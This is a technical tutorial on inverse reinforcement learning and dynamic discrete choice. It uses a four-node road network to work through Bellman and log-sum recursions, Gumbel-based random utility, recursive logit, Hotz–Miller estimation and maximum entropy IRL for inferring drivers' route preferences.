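# Estimating hidden rewards from observed trajectories with linear features and unobserved random parts

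## Inferring a driver's reward from recorded routes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. An observer assumes that someone's actions serve a purpose and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores each action) under which those actions make sense. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Economists also study the inverse problem, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they arrived at similar mathematics from separate starting points.

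*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues, 2021) uses data from Fortaleza, Brazil, where 272 roadside sensors log the number plates of passing cars. The data record each trip as a trajectory, a list of places in time order. A trajectory shows where the car went but not whether the driver wanted to save minutes, avoid traffic lights or stay on familiar streets. A planner who knew how drivers trade off these goals could predict what they would do if the city closed a street.

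People have trouble writing down the trade-offs they make when driving. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. So the observer lists features that might matter and estimates their weights from the routes. Any such list will omit some of what influences a driver, and the model represents the rest with a random part. Much of the disagreement in this field is about what that random part represents.

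### A road network as a decision process

The standard description of the driver's problem is a Markov decision process, which has a set of places (states), a set of moves available at each place, and a reward for each move. "Markov" means that what can happen next depends only on the current place. In general, a move may lead to several places with different probabilities, but Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues assume that a driver always reaches the place they choose, so a move is the choice of the next place. The destination is absorbing, which means that the trip ends there and the driver earns no further reward.

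A driver's route can be modelled as a series of decisions, one at each junction, or as a single choice from a menu of complete routes. On a real network that menu is enormous, and Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) note in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that an analyst does not observe which routes a traveller considered. Modelling the decisions at each junction removes the need for a menu but requires the Markov assumption that each decision depends only on the driver's current state, not on how the driver reached it. A driver who habitually turns left at a junction only when arriving from the north violates this assumption, unless the model includes the direction of arrival in the state.

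A small network will serve as the example throughout. Drivers start at A and want to reach D. The observer records two features of each link, minutes and traffic lights, and the true weights are −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per light. The observed part of the reward for a move from s to s′ is the weighted sum

r(s,s′) = Σ β_k φ_k(s,s′),

where φ_k is the amount of feature k on the link and β_k its weight.

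| Link | Minutes | Lights | Observed reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| A→C | 4 | 1 | −1.3 |
| B→C | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B→D | 5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| C→D | 5 | 0 | −1.0 |

Three routes lead from A to D.

| Route | Minutes | Lights | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABD | 10 | 1 | −2.5 |
| ACD | 9 | 1 | −2.3 |
| ABCD | 11 | 0 | −2.2 |

All the rewards are negative because driving is a burden, and the best route is the one with the reward closest to zero. These drivers dislike a light as much as two and a half minutes of driving, so they take the slowest route to avoid the only light on the fastest.

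A policy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, at every place. To find the best one without listing whole routes, the driver needs to know what each place is worth, that is, the total reward still to come from there. Write this as v(s). With no random part it satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over s′ of [ r(s,s′) + γ v(s′) ], with v(D) = 0.

The value of a place is the highest total, among the available moves, of the move's reward plus the value of the place where it ends. We solve the example by working backwards from the destination. From C there is one move, so v(C) = −1.0. From B the driver can go straight to D for −1.5 or through C for −0.2 − 1.0 = −1.2, so v(B) = −1.2. From A, going to B gives −1.0 − 1.2 = −2.2 and going to C gives −1.3 − 1.0 = −2.3. The best policy is therefore A to B, B to C, C to D.

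The discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. When γ is below 1, the Bellman equation always has exactly one solution, and Rawat and Rust note that repeated substitution from any starting guess converges to it. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues set γ = 1 for trips with a definite end, and the example does the same. Setting γ = 1 is also practical on a road network, because discounting here applies per move rather than per minute, which makes a route through more junctions look better than it is. With γ = 0.9, the lead of ABCD over ACD would grow from 0.1 to 0.21 on the same roads.

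### The inverse problem

So far, the weights were given and determined the route. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour, what it could sense and a model of its surroundings. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated this problem for Markov decision processes and gave three algorithms. The first assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and that there are few enough places to give each its own reward. The second also assumes a known policy but allows infinitely many places, so it represents the reward as a weighted sum of features. The third fits recorded routes because it assumes the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

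For the first case they proved an exact condition, which Jordan Alexander restates in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Their rewards attach to places and not to moves. Label the move that the agent takes at each place a₁. Then the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other move a,

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the rewards of the places, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and P_a contain the probabilities of landing in each place after the moves a₁ and a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each place to an agent who follows the observed policy. The condition therefore requires that the places the observed move leads to be, on average, at least as valuable as those any other move leads to.

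Many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere does, because every policy is then optimal, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out the reward. Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell chose the one under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. A linear program can compute this reward efficiently, but there is little reason to think it is the driver's own. Suppose a driver always takes ABCD, and the penalties for a minute and for a light each lie between 0 and 1. ABCD has one light fewer than ACD but takes two minutes more, so its lead is the penalty for a light minus twice the penalty for a minute. The lead is largest when the penalty is 1 for a light and 0 for a minute, although the driver who produced these data minds both.

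Abbeel and Ng took a different approach that does not require recovering the weights. A policy's feature totals are the sums of each feature along a trip, averaged over trips. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's average reward is the same weighted sum of its feature totals. Two policies with equal totals therefore earn equal average rewards, whatever the weights are. If the totals are instead within a distance t of each other, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the average rewards differ by at most t.

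Their algorithm works towards such a match in rounds, starting with an arbitrary policy and its totals. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert, the person it is copying, outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then solves the decision process for the best policy under those weights and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when the margin drops below the tolerance. It can then mix the collected policies, picking one at random at the start of each trip, so that the average totals come close to the expert's. If half the recorded trips were ACD and half ABCD, the average totals would be 10 minutes and half a light, and choosing between the two routes by coin toss would reproduce them.

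Abbeel and Ng also bounded the number of expert trajectories that this needs. With k features, each between 0 and 1, a tolerance t and a permitted failure probability δ, it suffices to have

m ≥ 2k / (t(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

With two features, γ = 0.9, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the worst-case guarantee requires about 175,000 trips. Far fewer may be enough in practice.

They state that the method "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". This hardly matters for copying a driver on an unchanged network. A driver who always takes ABCD has totals of 11 minutes and no lights, and a model with weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per light picks the same route and matches those totals exactly. But if roadworks add two minutes to the link from B to C, ABCD falls to −2.6 under the true weights and the driver switches to ACD, at −2.3. Under the model's weights, ABCD is −1.3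 and ACD is −1.4, so the model still picks ABCD. Anyone who wants to forecast the effect of a change in the network needs the true weights, or at least the right ratio between them.

### Why the model needs a random part

In the example, every driver with the true weights takes ABCD on every trip. If the observer records 999 such trips and one trip along ACD, the model gives the ACD trip a probability of zero. The probability of the whole data set is the product of the trip probabilities, so it is also zero. Rawat and Rust call this problem "statistical degeneracy". It arises because people in the same observed situation make different choices, which a model with one best move per situation cannot account for.

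Changing the weights does not help much. ACD is the best route if the driver minds a light less than two extra minutes of driving, and ABCD is the best if the driver minds it more. Both can be optimal only if the driver minds the two equally, or if neither time nor lights matter. A recorded trip along ABD is even harder to explain, because ABD takes a minute longer than ACD and has the same number of lights. No weights that penalize travel time can make it the best route, yet real data sets contain many such trips.

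Abbeel and Ng partly addressed this. They assumed only that the expert is trying to optimise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and they allowed the true reward to contain a residual term beyond the features. If the residual never exceeds some bound, the copied policy falls short of the expert by at most a fixed multiple of that bound. But estimation requires probabilities, and the observer cannot work out from the bound alone how often to expect ACD.

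The usual way to get them is the softmax rule. Let q(s,s′) be the value of moving from s to s′, counting both the reward for the move and the discounted value of what follows. The rule makes the probability of that move

p(s′|s) = exp(q(s,s′)/α) / Σ exp(q(s,s″)/α),

where the sum runs over all the moves s″ available at s. The scale α sets how strongly choices favour the better move. At B, going through C is worth −1.2 and going straight to D is worth −1.5. With α = 1 the rule sends 57% of drivers through C. With α = 0.1 it sends 95%, and as α shrinks towards zero the behaviour approaches the strict optimum. Every available move keeps some probability, so no single trip can refute the model. An odd trip merely counts against the weights that make it unlikely.

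At A, the calculation also needs the value a driver can expect on reaching B, where there are two possible moves. That value depends on where the randomness comes from.

### Where the randomness comes from

Some of the randomness in recorded routes comes from sensors that miss cars. In the example, suppose each place has a camera, and the one at C fails to read the plate of a driver who takes ABCD. The record then shows A, B, D, the same record that a trip along ABD would leave. An observer who takes it at face value will conclude that the driver chose a route with a light over the quicker ACD. Tran and colleagues keep such errors out of the reward by splitting the model into four layers: the environment, the driver's objective, the mechanism of choice, and the process that turns a trip into data. They write that "GPS error is not behavioral randomness." A model of the sensor corrects for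 these errors by giving the probability of each record for each trip the driver might have made.

Three further candidates lie within the driver's own decision, and they are easy to confuse because they all look like noise from outside. One is that the driver may know something the observer does not, such as a street market on one road or a child to drop off on another. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues model this by attaching to each place a hidden component that the driver sees before choosing and the observer never sees. Rawat and Rust describe the same device in economics, with one hidden number for each available move. In the example, ACD trails ABCD by only 0.1, so a private advantage for ACD worth more than half a minute of driving would reverse the choice. The driver is still choosing the best route, and the choice looks random only to someone who lacks the information.

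Rewards can also vary after the choice, for example because a lorry blocks the road or every light is green. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues also mention a reading in which the random term is the gap between the reward the driver receives after choosing and the part the recorded features explain. The two readings are not interchangeable if the driver learns of the gap only afterwards, because a driver who maximises average reward can respond only to the average of what is still unknown. If surprises average out to zero on every link, everyone still takes ABCD, even though some trips turn out better or worse than expected. Luck after the choice therefore cannot explain the variety in the recorded routes unless the driver learns of it in time to change course, in which case it is information known before the next choice.

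Finally, drivers make mistakes. They misjudge a distance or miss a turning, and end up on ACD although they would have preferred ABCD. On this view, the hidden part is the driver's error, not a component of the reward.

The softmax rule can represent either a driver's private information or a driver's errors. It can also be justified as a modelling principle that makes no claim about the driver's mind and avoids assuming more than the feature totals support. Tran and colleagues warn that interpretations like these lead to different predictions when circumstances change. For example, a navigation app that steered every ACD driver onto ABCD would help them slightly if they had chosen ACD by mistake, but would leave them worse off if they had private reasons for choosing it.

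## The view that drivers choose optimally on information the observer lacks

A driver who wants the highest reward has no reason to choose at random at a junction, because randomising between two moves lowers the average reward unless they are exactly tied. On the random-utility view, drivers therefore never choose at random, and their recorded routes vary because of information that the observer lacks. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues hold this view and criticise the usual practice in inverse reinforcement learning of giving the agent a random policy, because "in reality agents do not choose their actions at random".

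The view also predicts that drivers' choices should look less random as the observer's records improve. Suppose some drivers go through C because a school lies on that road. An observer who learns which drivers have children at the school can add a feature for it, which shrinks the hidden part of the reward. If those drivers were choosing at random, no new feature would help. Because records are never complete, this test can show that missing information explains some of the randomness, but it can't show that missing information explains all of it.

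### From a single choice to a whole trip

Rawat and Rust trace the approach to the economist Daniel McFadden, whose 1973 work dealt with one-off choices. In his model, a person picks the option with the highest utility from a finite menu. The researcher knows only part of what the person knows, and so writes each utility as an observed part plus a hidden part. If the hidden parts follow a suitable distribution, the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule, which economists call multinomial logit.

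In 1987 John Rust, co-author of the survey, extended McFadden's model to sequences of choices in a study of when Harold Zurcher replaced bus engines. Each choice in a sequence changes which options come next, so the value of a move has to include the hidden parts that the person will meet later and can't yet see.

Transport researchers had been working on a related problem. An older algorithm assigned traffic only to routes that it classed as efficient, so it sometimes left busy roads empty. Akamatsu (1996), in *Cyclic flows, Markov process and stochastic traffic assignment*, removed this restriction and showed that matrix operations could compute a logit distribution over all routes. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, turned the idea into recursive logit, a model that researchers could estimate from recorded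 trips. They proved that choosing link by link is equivalent to one multinomial logit choice among all possible routes, which are infinite in number if routes can contain loops. They applied the model to a network with more than 3,000 nodes and 7,000 links. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, describe the estimation task as "an inverse shortest path problem with noisy data".

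Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues reached the same model in 2021, starting from inverse reinforcement learning, and published a journal version in 2024. Rawat and Rust describe that version as an independent rediscovery of the economists' approach. Rust has an interest in this claim because part of the rediscovered work was his, but the equations support it. The 2021 paper cites McFadden but neither Rust's study nor recursive logit. The paper adds an application to sparse roadside sensors and a Bayesian method for estimating the weights.

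### One hidden number for each move

The model extends the state to (s, ε), where s is the place and ε is the hidden information. The driver sees both, but the observer sees only s. Each time the driver reaches a place, ε takes a new value, drawn from a distribution that depends only on that place. A driver at A therefore knows today's conditions on the roads to B and C, but not the value ε will take at B.

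Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues write the reward for a move as r(s,s′) + ε, with a single ε for each place. Taken literally, this formula can't make choices look random. At B, the observed totals are −1.2 through C and −1.5 straight to D. If ε is 2, they become 0.8 and 0.5, and going through C is still better by 0.3. An ε of any size cancels from the comparison, so every driver takes ABCD, as they would if there were no hidden part.

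The 2021 paper writes a single ε, but its next step uses a formula for the maximum of several independent random terms, which requires a separate draw for each option, as in the economists' version. The single ε is therefore a slip of notation, and the formulas that follow it are correct once ε is replaced by ε(s′), the hidden part of the move to s′.

With that change, the value of being at s and seeing ε is

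v*(s,ε) = max over s′ of [ r(s,s′) + ε(s′) + γ v(s′) ].

Here v(s′) is the expected value function, the average of v*(s′,ε′) over the hidden parts that the driver will find on reaching s′. Let q(s,s′) = r(s,s′) + γ v(s′), which is everything in the bracket except ε(s′). At each junction the driver faces one of McFadden's one-off choices, between options worth q(s,s′) + ε(s′). We still need to find the average value of the best option and the probability that each option is best.

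### Why the hidden parts have a Gumbel distribution

Both answers take a simple form if the hidden parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type I extreme value distribution. A Gumbel variable with location m and scale α falls below x with probability

exp(−exp(−(x − m)/α)).

Its density has a single peak and a longer tail to the right. The mean is m + 0.577α, so setting m = −0.577α makes the hidden part zero on average. The standard deviation is about 1.28α. In the example, where each minute of driving lowers the reward by 0.2, setting α = 1 makes the standard deviation of each move's hidden part equivalent to 6.4 minutes of driving.

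The useful property of this distribution is that the maximum of independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is again Gumbel. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof. Let the options at some junction have values q₁, q₂ and so on, before the hidden parts. The best total is below x only if every total is below x. Because the hidden parts are independent, the probabilities multiply:

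P(best ≤ x) = Π exp(−exp(−(x − m − qᵢ)/α)) = exp(−exp(−(x − m)/α) · Σ exp(qᵢ/α)).

Now define L = α ln Σ exp(qᵢ/α), so that the sum equals exp(L/α). The right-hand side becomes

exp(−exp(−(x − m − L)/α)),

which is the original Gumbel distribution shifted by L. Since the unshifted distribution has mean zero, the best option is worth L on average. The proof uses independence to multiply the probabilities and the common scale to collect the terms into one sum.

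Putting q(s,s′) back in place of qᵢ gives the log-sum recursion for the expected value function:

v(s) = α ln Σ exp([r(s,s′) + γ v(s′)]/α), with v(D) = 0.

It has the same structure as the ordinary Bellman equation, with a smooth function in place of the maximum.

To find the choice probabilities, we start with the probability density that option i is the best and has a total of x. This is the density of option i's total at x multiplied by the probability that all the other totals are lower. The product equals the density of the best total at x times the fraction exp(qᵢ/α) / Σ exp(qⱼ/α). The fraction does not depend on x, so integrating over all x leaves only the fraction, which is the softmax rule.

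Reinforcement learning researchers know this formula as the Boltzmann policy of an agent who acts at random. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues instead interpret it as the frequencies of choices that an observer who can't see ε will record.

No fact about driving favors the Gumbel distribution. Normally distributed hidden parts would be at least as natural, but they have no closed formula for either the average or the probabilities. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive and defend it because it saves computation. The softmax rule depends on this choice of distribution, but the argument that drivers have private information does not.

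### The example with hidden parts

Set α = γ = 1 and work backwards from the destination as before. From C there is one move, so v(C) = −1. At B there are two:

v(B) = ln(exp(−1.5) + exp(−0.2 − 1.0)) ≈ −0.646.

Without hidden parts, B was worth −1.2. With them it is worth 0.554 more, because the driver sees both on arriving and takes whichever road is better that day. Kang gives a limit for this gain, which at α = 1 is the logarithm of the number of options, or 0.693 for two. At C the driver has only one option, so the hidden part averages to zero.

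At A, the value of going to B is −1.0 − 0.646 = −1.646, and the value of going to C is −1.3 − 1.0 = −2.3. The recursion gives v(A) ≈ −1.227, and under the softmax rule 65.8% of drivers go to B. At B, 57.4% of them continue through C and the rest drive directly to D. Multiplying these probabilities along each route gives the route's share of trips.

| Route | Observed reward | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|
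| ABD | −2.5 | 28.0% |
| ACD | −2.3 | 34.2% |
| ABCD | −2.2 | 37.8% |

When γ = 1, the share also follows directly from the route's total reward. In the product of the move probabilities, the value of each place in the middle of the route appears once above and once below the fraction line and cancels, which leaves

P(route) = exp((total observed reward − v(A))/α).

Fosgerau and colleagues proved this equivalence, and the maximum-entropy approach arrives at the same distribution from different premises. The distribution gives ABD a share of exp(−2.5 + 1.227) = 0.280 of the trips, whereas the model without a random part could not explain ABD.

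Because of this equivalence, route data can't distinguish a driver who learns the hidden parts at each junction on the way from one who leaves home with a private opinion of each complete route, represented by a separate Gumbel draw per route. Both produce the same route shares. A driver who knows the hidden parts of every link before setting out would behave differently, because a route's hidden part would then be a sum of several Gumbel variables, which does not have a Gumbel distribution.

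If the hidden parts are real rewards, they also matter when evaluating a change to the network. Suppose the city closes the link from B to D. The closure harms nobody if only recorded features count, because the best route on those features does not use the link. In the random-utility model, v(A) falls from −1.227 to −1.556, a loss equivalent to 1.6 extra minutes of driving for the average driver, because the link was sometimes the best choice for reasons the observer does not see. A planner who treated those choices as errors would not count the full loss.

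### Computing the expected value function

The example has no loops, so one pass backwards from D is enough to compute the values. On a road network with loops, the value of each junction depends on the values of its neighbours, which also depend on it. For γ below 1, Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues solve the recursion by fixed-point iteration. They start with v = 0 everywhere, insert this guess in the right-hand side of the recursion, use the result as the next guess and repeat.

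Their proof that this works uses two properties of the log-sum. Raising the guess by a constant c at every place raises the result by exactly γc, and raising the guess anywhere never lowers the result. If two guesses differ by at most d, the second lies between the first minus d and the first plus d, so after one round its result lies between the first result minus γd and the first result plus γd. Each round thus multiplies the largest difference by at most γ. The mapping is therefore a contraction and has exactly one fixed point, which the iteration approaches from any start.

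Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues stop the iteration when no value changes by more than a set tolerance in one round. The remaining error can be larger than that tolerance. Rawat and Rust bound it by the last change divided by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of up to 1, equivalent to five minutes of driving in the example.

For γ = 1 the proof fails, because the differences need not shrink. But a change of variables makes the recursion linear. Let z(s) = exp(v(s)/α) and u(s,s′) = exp(r(s,s′)/α). Taking exponentials of both sides turns the log-sum into

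z(s) = Σ u(s,s′) z(s′), with z(D) = 1.

This system can be written as (I − U)z = 1_D, where U is the matrix of the numbers u(s,s′), with a row of zeros for D, and 1_D is a column with a 1 for D and zeros elsewhere. In the example, the solution is z(C) = 0.368, z(B) = 0.524 and z(A) = 0.293, and their logarithms are the values found above.

Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues state that if I − U is nonsingular, meaning that it has an inverse, then the expected value function exists and this system yields it. The statement is false. Take three junctions, each linked to the other two at a reward of −0.5 and each with an exit to the destination at −1, and let α = 1. All three junctions look the same, so they share one value of z, which must satisfy

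z = 2 exp(−0.5) z + exp(−1) = 1.213 z + 0.368.

The matrix I − U has an inverse, so the system has exactly one solution, z ≈ −1.73. But z must be an exponential, and a negative number has no real logarithm, so no expected value function exists.

The hidden parts cause this. A driver who never exits chooses between two onward roads at each junction, and the larger of the two hidden parts averages ln 2 = 0.693. Taking the road subtracts 0.5, so each further move adds 0.193 on average, and the driver does best by circling forever. z(s) should equal the sum of exp(total reward/α) over all routes from s to the destination. Each extra move between junctions doubles the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each by 0.607, so their total weight grows by a factor of 1.213 per move and the sum diverges. The inverse of I − U equals this sum only if the powers of U shrink to zero, which is the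 condition the existence result requires.

Ordinary streets can violate this condition. With two onward roads, α = 1 and a cost of 0.2 per minute, a link without traffic lights has to take at least 3.5 minutes to make circling unprofitable, and many city blocks take less. The required cost rises with the number of onward options. If each of Fortaleza's 272 sensors were reachable in one move from every other, at equal rewards, each move would have to cost more than ln 271, or about 5.6. Mai and Frejinger (2022), in *Undiscounted recursive path choice models*, examined the γ = 1 case and proved that the recursion is a contraction only under certain assumptions about the parameter values. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues set γ = 1 when they estimate weights, but compute v by the fixed-point iteration that they had justified only for γ below 1. The iteration still converges when the powers of U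 shrink to zero, but on the three-junction network the values grow without limit.

Discounting guarantees a solution, but the solution may not be sensible. With γ = 0.9, the three-junction network has a finite value function, but drivers exit with a probability of only 3.7% at each junction and make about 27 decisions on a trip that could take one. In *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025) propose a limit on each route's total cost, such as a deadline. The probability of a move then depends on how much of the limit the driver has already used, so the accumulated cost becomes part of the state. If costs are positive and come in discrete steps, no driver can return to the same extended state, and the linear system always has a unique solution.

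A deadline rules out endless routes but leaves the incentive to wander. On the three-junction network with a limit that allows ten moves before the exit, the routes that use all ten are together 6.9 times as probable as leaving at once. When weights make circling worthwhile, it is usually better to conclude that the weights are wrong, or that the hidden parts are too large or too independent. The 2026 review by Tran and colleagues lists attention to such loops among the "modeling assumptions, not implementation details".

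### Estimating the weights by maximum likelihood

When the weights are unknown, the observer sets α = 1 as the unit of reward and finds the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. Suppose 1,000 recorded trips divide exactly as the model predicts, with 280 along ABD, 342 along ACD and 378 along ABCD. ABD has the same number of lights as ACD but takes one minute longer. By the formula for route shares, the weight of a minute is therefore the logarithm of 280/342, which is −0.2. ABCD takes two minutes longer than ACD and has one light fewer, and the logarithm of 378/342 is 0.1. The two extra minutes contribute −0.4, so the missing light must contribute 0.5, which means that the weight of a light is −0.5.

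This improves on the methods that have no random part. When every driver took ABCD, weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per light reproduced the data as well as the true weights did. With hidden parts in the model, the less popular routes provide evidence of how much drivers give up to take them. The 1,000 trips are now about 36 times as probable under the true weights as under the alternative weights.

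A real network has far more routes than weights, and no set of weights will fit the observed route shares exactly. The standard method is Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, in which an outer loop proposes weights and an inner loop solves the log-sum recursion for them. The inner loop does this once for each destination in the data, which gives the probability of every recorded move. The outer loop then multiplies these probabilities and adjusts the weights to increase the product, until no adjustment helps. A Bayesian sampler must also compute a new value function for each set of weights it tries.

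Most of the computation is in the inner loop. Simple iteration is slow when γ is close to 1. Newton's method needs few rounds, but according to Rawat and Rust, the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states unless the problem has some structure to exploit. Road networks have such structure, since each junction connects to only a few others. The inner loop can also fail. The outer loop may try weights near zero before it reaches good ones, and at those weights a network with loops may have no value function. Tran, Mai and Hoang report that estimation of recursive logit is unstable on networks with many loops, which most real road networks have.

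One alternative treats the values as additional unknowns and maximises the likelihood with the recursion as a constraint, so it needs no inner loop. Su and Judd, who proposed it, reported that it was much faster. According to Rawat and Rust, it was faster only because the comparison used slow iteration in the inner loop, and the two methods take about the same time when the inner loop uses Newton's method.

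### The Hotz–Miller shortcut

In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the recursion again for every trial set of weights. An observer can use the recorded frequencies of drivers' choices at each place to work out what lies ahead of a driver, without first knowing the weights that produced those choices.

When rewards are weighted sums of features, the calculation has two parts. For each move, the observer first computes the average feature totals from there to the destination, assuming that drivers make later choices with the recorded frequencies. These totals do not depend on the weights. The observer then adds the hidden rewards that drivers can expect on the way. A driver who takes a move has usually seen something good about it. If the hidden parts of rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, the average hidden part of a chosen move is −α ln p, where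 p is the probability of choosing it, so the average is larger for less popular moves.

In the example, 57.4% of the drivers at B go through C and 42.6% go straight to D. The hidden parts of the chosen moves average −ln 0.574 = 0.554 for the first group and −ln 0.426 = 0.854 for the second, or 0.682 over both. The options at A then look like this:

| Move at A | Expected minutes to D | Expected lights to D | Expected hidden reward after A |
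|---|---|---|---|
| To B | 10.574 | 0.426 | 0.682 |
| To C | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The weight of a minute is β₁ and the weight of a light is β₂. At A, the log-odds of choosing B over C must equal the difference between the rows, 1.574β₁ − 0.574β₂ + 0.682. The recorded frequencies of 65.8% and 34.2% give log-odds of 0.654. At B, going through C takes one more minute and avoids one light, so the log-odds of going through C are β₁ − β₂, which the recorded frequencies put at 0.3. Solving these two equations gives the true weights, β₁ = −0.2 and β₂ = −0.5, without solving the log-sum recursion.

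When there are more data points than weights, the observer fits an ordinary logit model to these columns instead of solving equations. The observer does the dynamic part of the work only once, at the start. For K features, Rawat and Rust count K + 1 linear systems, one for each feature and one for the hidden rewards, so the example, with two features, needs three.

Errors in the recorded frequencies carry over into the expected totals and then into the weights, and a move that no recorded driver took has a frequency of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. Kang objects that the method also needs estimates of where each action leads, which are hard to obtain when there are many variables. This matters little on a road network, where a driver who chooses the road to C arrives at C. The greater difficulty there is recording enough choices. Drivers at the same junction behave differently depending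 on where they are going, so the observer needs separate frequencies for each pair of place and destination. Fortaleza's 272 sensors form 73,712 such pairs, and the data of Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues contain 48,920 trips, mostly of six or seven recorded places each, so many pairs would have few recorded choices or none.

Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this problem in 2002 by repeating the procedure. After a first estimate of the weights, they compute the choice probabilities that the model implies, substitute them for the recorded frequencies, and estimate the weights again. Rawat and Rust report that the repetitions, if they converge, give the same estimate as the nested fixed point algorithm and usually require solving the dynamic problem fewer times. A poor first estimate can still lead to a good result because, near the solution, small errors in the choice probabilities have almost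 no effect on the values computed from them.

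## The view that the estimate should assume nothing beyond the observed feature totals

The random-utility model assumes that drivers always choose the best option and that the information the observer lacks follows a Gumbel distribution. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, needed neither assumption. Like Abbeel and Ng, they required the model to reproduce the drivers' average feature totals. Many distributions over routes can meet this requirement, so they then asked which one an observer should choose.

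### Choosing among distributions that fit

In the example, drivers average 10.04 minutes and 0.622 lights per trip. Suppose at first that the observer records only the lights. ABD and ACD have one light each and ABCD has none, so the average fixes the share of ABCD at 37.8%. The other 62.2% of trips could be split between ABD and ACD in any proportion.

Ziebart and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for choosing a probability distribution on partial information. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

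H(P) = −Σ P(route) ln P(route).

Entropy is zero if every trip takes the same route and highest if all routes are equally likely, which for three routes gives ln 3, or 1.099. Assigning the whole 62.2% to ACD gives an entropy of 0.663. Dividing it equally between two routes gives 1.094, the highest value consistent with the average number of lights. The maximum-entropy estimate is therefore 31.1% for each of the two routes, since an observer who knows only about lights has no reason to favour either.

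The true shares are 28.0% for ABD and 34.2% for ACD, because drivers also care about minutes. An estimate that assumes nothing beyond the recorded totals will miss whatever those totals leave out. Once the observer also records minutes, the three shares must satisfy three equations (two averages and a sum of 100%). Only one distribution satisfies them, so entropy plays no part in the choice. A real network has far more routes than features, so many distributions still fit, and the maximum entropy principle is needed to pick one.

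*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions a formal argument for the principle, which is that the maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case log loss. Log loss is −ln of the probability the forecast gave to the route the driver takes. In the worst case, an opponent chooses the true distribution, subject only to the average number of lights. The equal split has an average loss of 1.094 whatever the opponent does. A forecast that gives 40% to ABD and 22.2% to ACD has an average loss of 1.304 if all the drivers on those two routes take ACD. This is a good reason to use the maximum-entropy forecast when nothing else is known, but it is not evidence that drivers behave this way.

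### Feature weights as Lagrange multipliers

The method of Lagrange multipliers finds the distribution with the highest entropy. Let f_k(route) be the total of feature k along a route and F_k its observed average. Each average gets a multiplier β_k, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 gets a multiplier μ. The function to maximise is

−Σ P ln P + Σ β_k (Σ P f_k − F_k) + μ (Σ P − 1),

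where the sums containing P run over all routes. Setting the derivative with respect to one route's probability to zero gives

−ln P(route) − 1 + Σ β_k f_k(route) + μ = 0,

and therefore

P(route) = exp(Σ β_k f_k(route)) / Z.

Z is the sum of the exponentials over all routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent is a weighted sum of features. If we read the multipliers as feature weights, the exponent is the route's total observed reward, although the premises did not mention a reward. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route e times as likely.

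The example shows what determines the sign of a weight. The estimate based on lights alone implies an average trip of 10.07 minutes. The observed average is slightly lower, at 10.04, so the weight on minutes has to be negative.

To find the multipliers, the observer can maximise the likelihood of the recorded trips. The average log-probability of a trip is Σ β_k F_k − ln Z. The derivative of ln Z with respect to β_k is the average of feature k that the model predicts, so the gradient is

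observed average of feature k − predicted average of feature k.

The likelihood is highest where the two averages agree, which is the original constraint, so maximum entropy and maximum likelihood give the same weights. In the example, these are −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per light, the only weights that reproduce the observed average minutes and lights. In general, the weights are unique unless some combination of features has the same total on every route.

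Feature averages from a small sample contain errors, and matching the averages exactly would fit those errors too. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for uncertainty in the averages adds a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, with a heavier penalty for features whose averages are less certain.

### Backward pass, forward pass, update

A real network has too many routes to list, so the algorithm computes the predicted averages by working from place to place. Ziebart and colleagues attach rewards to places, but the example attaches them to links. With rewards on links, each round works as follows.

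The backward pass solves the random-utility model's linear recursion for z, with α = 1. When all weights are zero, exp(r) is 1 on every link, so z(s) is the number of routes from s to the destination, with z(C) = 1, z(B) = 2 and z(A) = 3. The probability of a move from s to s′ is exp(r) z(s′)/z(s), so two thirds of drivers go from A to B, and half of those continue through C.

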